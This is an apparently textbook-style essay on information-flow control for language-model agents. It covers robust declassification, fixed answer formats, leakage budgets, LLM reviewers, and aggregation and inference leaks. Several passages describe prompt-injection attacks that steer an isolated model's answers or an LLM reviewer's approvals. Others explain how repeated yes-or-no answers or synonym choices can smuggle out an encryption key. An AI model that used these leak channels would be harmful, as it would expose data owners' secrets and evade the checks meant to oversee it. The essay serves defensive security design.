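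Robust declassification rules this out. Sabelfeld and Sands credit the idea to Zdancewic and Myers, who compared an attacker who only watches with one who can also change untrusted inputs. If the first attacker can't tell two sets of secrets apart, the second must not be able to either. Suppose two versions of the notebooks record the same amount of solvent but different yields. An attacker who only watches the agent's messages sees the same figure in both cases, but one who alters the email sees two different yields, so the agent's behavior isn't robust. If the chemist had named the figure herself and the agent followed only her instructions, altering the email would not have changed what the agent released.

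Costa and colleagues note that FIDES enforces a form of robust declassification when it uses its integrity policy alone. This policy treats any release based on trusted inputs as intentional, even if the agent misunderstands the chemist and sends the supplier a whole notebook. No attacker has influenced that release, so it still counts as robust. The system therefore also needs a rule about what may be released.

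### Limiting the form of an answer

FIDES can also limit how much an answer can reveal. The planner gives the isolated model a restricted document and specifies the form of the answer in advance. Constrained decoding enforces this form by letting the model pick only tokens that fit it. If the answer must be yes or no, an instruction hidden in the document cannot make the model write anything else.

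The answer's label gains a third part, next to secrecy and integrity, that records its form. Costa and colleagues rank the forms by how much information they can carry:

yes or no < a choice from a fixed list < free text.

A policy can then treat forms of output differently. Suppose the isolated model reads the memo from project B and answers whether it reports a safety problem with the solvent. The answer is labeled "Confidential {B}, yes or no". The laboratory could allow yes-or-no answers about safety to go to all 40 staff but restrict free text from the same memo to the nine people on project B.

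In the calendar task described earlier, the planner reads only a yes or no from the isolated model. If the answer is yes, the planner has the isolated model put the meeting details into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. An attacker's email could cause a false yes, which would create an unwanted calendar entry, but one bit is too little to give the planner new instructions.

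Even when the form of an answer limits the leak to one bit, an outsider may be able to choose which bit. For example, if the isolated model reads a Secret memo about a merger together with an outsider's email, the email might tell it to answer yes if the price is above $10 million. The release then isn't robust, because the outsider has chosen what it reveals. A system can detect this from the labels, because the email makes the answer untrusted. A policy for releasing secrets should therefore require the answer to be trusted as well as short.

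Costa and colleagues left fixed-format answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so the completion rates given earlier don't measure how well this method works in practice.

### How much repeated answers can carry

An answer chosen from n possibilities carries at most log₂ n bits. The last column of the table shows how many answers it takes to reveal a 128-bit encryption key, if the attacker can choose the questions and the model answers them correctly.

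| Form of answer | Most it can carry | Answers needed for the key |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 128 |
| Choice among three | 1.58 bits | 81 |
| Choice among 16 | 4 bits | 32 |
| 100 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 1,661 bits | 1 |

In the yes-or-no attack, the attacker asks whether the first bit of the key is 1, then whether the second is, and so on. Each answer satisfies a policy that allows yes-or-no answers, but together they reveal the key. If outsiders can see that the model refused or crashed, that failure is a third possible outcome, and each question can reveal up to 1.58 bits.

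The label doesn't register the repetition. Joining two labels joins their parts separately, so

(Confidential {B}, yes or no) ⊔ (Confidential {B}, yes or no) = (Confidential {B}, yes or no).

Two yes-or-no answers can carry two bits of a key, and 128 can carry an entire 128-bit key, but the combined label is still "yes or no". Changing the list of forms wouldn't fix this, because joining any label with itself gives the same label. Tracking the total leak requires adding up the bits released by each answer.

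The system could enforce a running budget by keeping a total for each secret, adding log₂ n bits whenever it releases an answer chosen from n possibilities, and refusing any release that would push the total over a limit. With a limit of 10 bits, it could release ten yes-or-no answers or six answers with three possibilities each. The total has to cover all users and conversations, because otherwise 13 users with 10 bits each could pool their answers and recover a 128-bit key.

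The system should deduct from the leakage budget based on the form of each answer, not on how informative the answer turned out to be. Refusals then depend only on which questions people have asked, so they reveal nothing about the secret. However, ordinary questions use up the budget, and an attacker can exhaust it on purpose to stop further releases. The right budget depends on the secret. Revealing ten bits of a 128-bit key leaves 2¹¹⁸ possibilities, while a single bit can reveal whether someone has a disease.

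Restricting the questions an attacker can ask also slows leaks. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a rule that permits only tests of whether a secret equals a given value. Repeated tests can eventually reveal the whole secret, but finding a four-digit PIN this way can take 9,999 guesses. An attacker who could ask any yes-or-no question would need at most 14.

### People, filters and language models as reviewers

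Many useful answers need more than a few bits, so someone or something has to review free text. Purple Penelope, a program from the British company Qinetiq, left the decision to the user. According to *Multilevel Security*, the program added high-water-mark labels to Windows but let users give their work any label they liked. To lower a label, users had to confirm the release through a trusted path, a connection to the security software that other programs can't control, and the program recorded every downgrade. One of the people who wrote the policy said that they couldn't stop deliberate leaks and just wanted to make sure they arrested the right person.

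The confirmation step stops malicious software from releasing a file without the user noticing, but the software can still hide secret data inside a file that the user means to release. Over-labeling also makes users less likely to read what they approve.

A guard often connects networks at different levels, filtering each message before passing it down. *Multilevel Security* describes one for a US system that plans troop movements. Planners work at a high classification, and their plans later go out as orders at lower levels. The guard checks the content of each record to determine whether it can be released. Fixed rules can work on records whose fields have known meanings and permitted values, but they work much less well on a language model's prose. For example, a filter that searches for a project's code name will miss a sentence that describes the project without naming it.

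A language model can recognize such a sentence, and it can read far more text than a person. Štorek and colleagues measured how well models detect prompt injections and privacy leaks in records of agents' work. They used their influence scores to direct a small reviewer, Qwen 3 8B, to the most important passages, which raised its F2 score by up to 17% on average. With this help, it matched or beat GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, at less than an eightieth of the cost. On AgentDojo, it read 27 to 37% as many tokens as a reviewer that read the full records.

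F2 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the first, so it can't be converted into a miss rate. A reviewer with an F2 score of 0.90 might miss 12% of violations and raise no false alarms, or miss none while 36% of its alarms are false. Only the second would be acceptable for Secret documents. The reviewers in the tests also had to judge whether an agent had broken a rule, which is different from deciding whether a paragraph is harmless enough to release. Comparable figures for human reviewers and military guards seem to be scarce, so it is hard to say which kind of reviewer makes the fewest mistakes.

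A language model that reviews text can also be manipulated by instructions in that text. If such an instruction can produce an approval, untrusted text controls what is released, and the declassification isn't robust. *SafeFlow* (2026) therefore holds back irreversible transmissions to outsiders until they meet fixed conditions. A model's explanation can point to evidence for those conditions but can't authorize the release. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) similarly distinguishes influencing a release from having authority over it, and tests how mistakes in assessing an answer carry through the approval step. An approval step that works correctly will still publish a secret if the assessor wrongly judged it harmless.

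One safe arrangement is to let the model block releases but never approve them. A manipulated model could then fail to block a release, but a person or a fixed rule would still have to approve it.

### Automatic downgrading from a system-high machine

Some security specialists argue that no software can safely downgrade anything from a system-high machine, where every file is treated as having the highest label. Any program on the machine may have read any secret, and a malicious one could hide what it read in a harmless-looking file. For example, it could encode one bit in a weather report by choosing between "rain" and "showers", and a long report with 128 such choices could contain a 128-bit encryption key. A filter can't rely on the file's format, wording or label as evidence of safety, because the same program could have produced all three. The argument also applies to a language model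 that was trained on secret files, or that has read them along with an attacker's instructions.

However, human review has much the same problem. A person can see that a weather report mentions no troop positions, but won't notice that its choice of synonyms encodes a key. The argument therefore gives reason to distrust any review of free text from such a machine, though a person may still judge the visible meaning better than a filter.

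The argument is much weaker for answers with a fixed form. Suppose a trusted program outside the machine accepts only a temperature from 60 possible values, one of eight wind directions, and yes or no for rain, then writes the weather report itself. There are 960 possible reports, so if the program also controls when they go out, even a malicious machine can send less than 10 bits in each one. The program doesn't need to detect hidden data to enforce this limit.

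Guards can also try to destroy data hidden in richer files, for example by turning a document into a plain image or compressing a photograph to remove fine details. This makes hiding data harder but doesn't set a firm limit on how much gets through.

Sometimes the organization can avoid downgrading. If the weather report came from an Unclassified network, that network probably still has a copy that no program on the Secret machine has touched, and staff can release that copy instead. Someone on the Unclassified side should choose which report to release, because if the Secret machine picks one of 1,000 reports, its choice can still leak about 10 bits of Secret information.

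## When the inherited label is too low

The join can also give an output too low a label, because a combination of facts can need more protection than any of them does alone. Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when someone puts them together, but if they are all labeled Public, the join of their labels is Public too.

### Classification by compilation

Under President Obama's executive order on classified information, US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that qualifies for classification and that the individual items don't reveal. The Mack Institute at the Wharton School gives the example of a satellite image of a field, which may need no protection until someone adds the date, time, location and details of the satellite's orbit.

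Suppose the location of any one missile silo is Unclassified, but a list of all 500 locations is Secret. The join of 500 Unclassified labels is Unclassified, so if a model assembles the list from 500 documents, the list inherits a label two levels too low. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article, uses a similar example to show how hard such a rule is to apply, asking what label a list of 23 silos should have, or a list of 499.

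The chapter argues against classifying compilations to which the compiler has added nothing of substance. If every item is unclassified, an adversary can collect the items and make the same compilation. To protect it, officials must therefore classify at least one item. Denning uses the same logic to argue against labels higher than the join.

Releasing several unclassified items can do damage even if releasing any one of them alone would not, so the author is also wrong to infer that any number can be released safely because one can. A thief can do little with half of a safe's combination but can open the safe with both halves.

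The first argument is stronger, but it depends on how easily an adversary can collect the pieces. In a case decided in 1982, a reporter asked the US Army for ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release them all, noting that different people could have requested the ratings one unit at a time. The appeals court reversed that decision and accepted the Army's argument for classifying the full set. By then the Army had made even a single unit's ratings Confidential, in line with the chapter's advice to classify the pieces.

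### Aggregation and inference in databases

Designers of multilevel databases have studied the same problem. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes aggregation from inference. Aggregation occurs when an organization deliberately gives a collection a higher label than any of its items, as with the silos. Inference occurs when users deduce restricted information from data they are allowed to see.

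Some aggregation problems have a simple fix. Employees' names and a list of salary figures may both be Public, while the link between a name and a salary is Confidential. The designer can store the links in a separate table labeled Confidential. Anyone who matches names with salaries must then read that table, so the join of the labels is correctly Confidential. This doesn't work for the silos, because the list only contains more items of the same kind.

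Inference may take no more than arithmetic. Suppose the laboratory labels each salary Confidential {Salary} but publishes the average. In March, its 40 staff earn an average of $60,000. In April it hires one more person, nobody else's pay changes, and the average rises to $60,500. The new employee therefore earns

41 × $60,500 − 40 × $60,000 = $80,500.

Both averages are Public, so if a model does this calculation, the join labels the new employee's salary Public.

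Lin, whose work Ashby and colleagues summarize, defined an aggregation problem as any case in which the true classification of a combination differs from the join. The join is too high for a single average, which may be harmless even though each salary behind it is Confidential, and too low for the pair of averages.

### Facts that a model derives from public documents

Language models can read and combine many documents with little effort, so the difficulty of collecting the pieces no longer protects a restricted fact much. A model that has only Public documents may work out such a fact, and the inheritance formula labels its answer Public. Noninterference still holds, since no restricted data affected the answer. Ashby and colleagues point out that an inference gives the same result even if the database never contained the secret.

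A language model can combine the documents in its context with general knowledge from its training, whereas some early research assumed that users could draw only on the database itself. The model may also add judgment. The 1992 chapter accepts that a compilation may need classifying if an expert has selected the reliable sources or evaluated them. A model that weighs conflicting documents and draws a conclusion does something similar, so its conclusion may need a stricter label than any of the inputs.

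*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how an agent could identify someone this way. A person posts a screenshot of an email accepting their first paper at a security conference, with the name hidden. Another post mentions food near campus and shows the person's city. The conference publishes its list of papers, with authors and affiliations. An agent can combine these to narrow the list to first authors at universities in that city, and perhaps to one person.

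*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measures how often a model can combine harmless answers into a sensitive one. The researchers wrote 119 scenarios in which several agents each held one table of data, and no single table revealed the sensitive fact. In their main example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another has purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. Together the tables suggest that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is checking himself for one. When the agents simply reasoned about each question before answering, an attacking model obtained the sensitive fact in over 60% of cases. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan, so this is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

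A correct answer also doesn't prove that the documents revealed anything. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, gave six systems, four of them language models, the public records of 16 invented companies. The systems answered up to 128 questions about each company's private affairs, such as whether it was about to be sold. Al Ameen divides the score into two parts:

share correct = (share of answers the records support × share of those the system finds) + lucky guesses.

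All six systems got the same 56 questions wrong every time. Guessing the most common answer was right 26% of the time, and such guesses accounted for most of every system's score. For example, if the records supported 20% of the answers and a system found 80% of those, it would score 16% by reading, and correct guesses on another 26% would raise its score to 42%. Success rates can therefore greatly overstate how much the documents reveal, and a rule that restricted every plausible answer about a secret would restrict many guesses.

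US guidance on AI concentrates on what people put into a model. In a March notice, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) bars agency staff from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems that are connected to the internet or not approved for such material. The notice doesn't mention compilations or labels on outputs, but it requires agencies to follow Obama's order, so the compilation rule still applies. ISOO's current list of notices includes a 2017 clarification of that rule. DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* also warns that unclassified information may become classified when someone aggregates it. But an employee could obey the restrictions on inputs, give a chatbot only unclassified documents, and still receive a compilation that should be classified.

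### Wrong and missing labels

An output's label can also be too low because one of its sources has the wrong label. Siddiqui and colleagues assume that input labels are correct, and every method that computes a label from other labels depends on the same assumption. Ashby and colleagues describe systems that label new data with the level at which the user logged in. If someone cleared for Secret types Secret information during an Unclassified session, everyone can read it. A system with a higher security rating has the same problem, because it enforces the wrong label.

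Missing labels are easier to handle than incorrect ones because software can detect them. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest a strict default that gives unlabeled documents the highest label in the lattice. This protects an unlabeled merger plan, but it also gives the highest label to every answer that draws on an unlabeled lunch menu.

The US rules for people, by contrast, call for less protection when there is significant doubt about new information. Information that is already classified stays classified even if some of its markings are missing, and anyone who uses it in a new document must consult the appropriate authority about the missing ones. A person can do that for one document, but a search program that retrieves thousands of passages needs an automatic default.

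The strict default doesn't help when a document's label is wrong. Suppose 1% of the documents in a store have labels that are too low, and each answer draws on 20 documents chosen independently. About 18% of answers then draw on at least one mislabeled document, although some of those still get a high enough label from another source.

Few published figures seem to exist on how much organizational data is unlabeled or mislabeled, so an organization would need to check a sample of its own files. If reviewers find no mistakes in 300 files chosen at random, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In a store of a million files, that could still leave almost 10,000 with the wrong label.

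### Raising the label of named combinations

An organization can list the combinations it considers sensitive and add their labels to the join:

L(output) = L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ) ⊔ L(K), for every listed combination K that the inputs x₁ to xₙ complete.

Researchers designed a database system called Lock Data Views to apply such rules to each query result, using a record of earlier queries.

Another option is to raise the labels of a few items so that the ordinary join works. Lin gives an example with ten items and four sensitive combinations: {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}. Every combination contains A or F. If the owner raises the labels of those two items, nobody can complete a combination from the other eight. However, people who need only A or F lose access to it if they lack the higher clearance.

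Both methods miss combinations that nobody thought to list. They can also miss substitutes for listed items. If the employees of Division A are the people who work in Building 1, a rule that protects one roster must also protect the other. A language model makes this harder because it can draw the same fact from a differently worded document. It can also supply a missing item from its training, so that the inputs never contain the full combination.

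The owner can also make the source documents vaguer. Al Ameen replaced revealing statements with true but less specific ones. Four language models then could not recover any planted fact that had a single source, and the method took 40% less editing than deletion. The result doesn't cover facts that a reader pieces together from several documents, and an organization can't rewrite what others have published about it.

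### Checking the content of the output

A content classifier estimates an output's sensitivity from its text, so it might catch a sensitive fact that the model derived from public documents or took from a mislabeled file. But according to Davis (2026), commercial tools for preventing data leaks mostly detect sensitive data by keywords or text patterns, even though sensitivity depends on context. Davis investigates whether language models can do better.

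Even a fairly accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms if under-labeled outputs are rare. Suppose 100 outputs in 100,000 have labels that are too low, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 90 outputs, misses 10, and wrongly flags about 5,000 others. Raising the labels of all flagged outputs would add to over-labeling, and reviewing them by hand would take a lot of work.

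A classifier also can't identify an ordinary-looking statement as a restricted fact unless it has some information about the secret, and its decisions may then reveal that information. If someone asks about five possible merger partners and the system blocks only one answer, the block suggests which company is the partner. A label that depends on restricted data leaks in the same way. A classifier that checks each answer separately would also allow all 500 silo locations, one at a time.

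### Limiting what one user may gather

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, finds that controls on individual steps are less effective against leaks from combined responses than against any other kind of leak. To prevent these leaks, a system has to consider what a user has already received.

In an example from Ashby and colleagues, a database has 1,000 records and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. The owner can divide the records into ten blocks of 100 and let each user read three, but then someone who needs a single record from a fourth block can't get it. Motro, Marks and Jajodia proposed a more flexible method that counts the different records each user has seen and refuses any query that would take the total over a limit. Their method handles only simple queries on a single table. To apply it to a language model, a system would also have to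 work out which facts each answer disclosed.

Patil and colleagues tested two defenses that take earlier questions into account. In one, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to learn. In the other, the agents share their records of past questions and vote, and any one of them can block an answer.

| Defense | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
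|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 31–39% | 64–76% |
| Estimating the questioner's aims | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Sharing records and voting | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The ranges cover different models, but the blocking rate in the first row includes only two of the three. Voting blocked most of the sensitive questions and interfered less with harmless work than estimating the questioner's aims did. But the researchers told the agents in both defenses which pieces of information were sensitive, so the results don't show how well either defense would protect a combination that nobody had identified as sensitive.

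Limits for individual users can also conflict with clearances. Under a rule considered in the 1992 chapter, 100 different Confidential items together count as Secret. Someone cleared for Confidential could read one report with 60 items and another with 50 others, and would then know Secret information without having received a Secret document. Refusing the second report would prevent this but deny the reader a document that their clearance permits.

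These limits also fail if several people pool what they learn, which the trial court in the Army case suggested could happen. A single total for all users would prevent this, but it has the same drawbacks as a shared leakage budget. Neither kind of total includes what a user finds elsewhere, so someone could get 300 records from the database and the rest from public websites.
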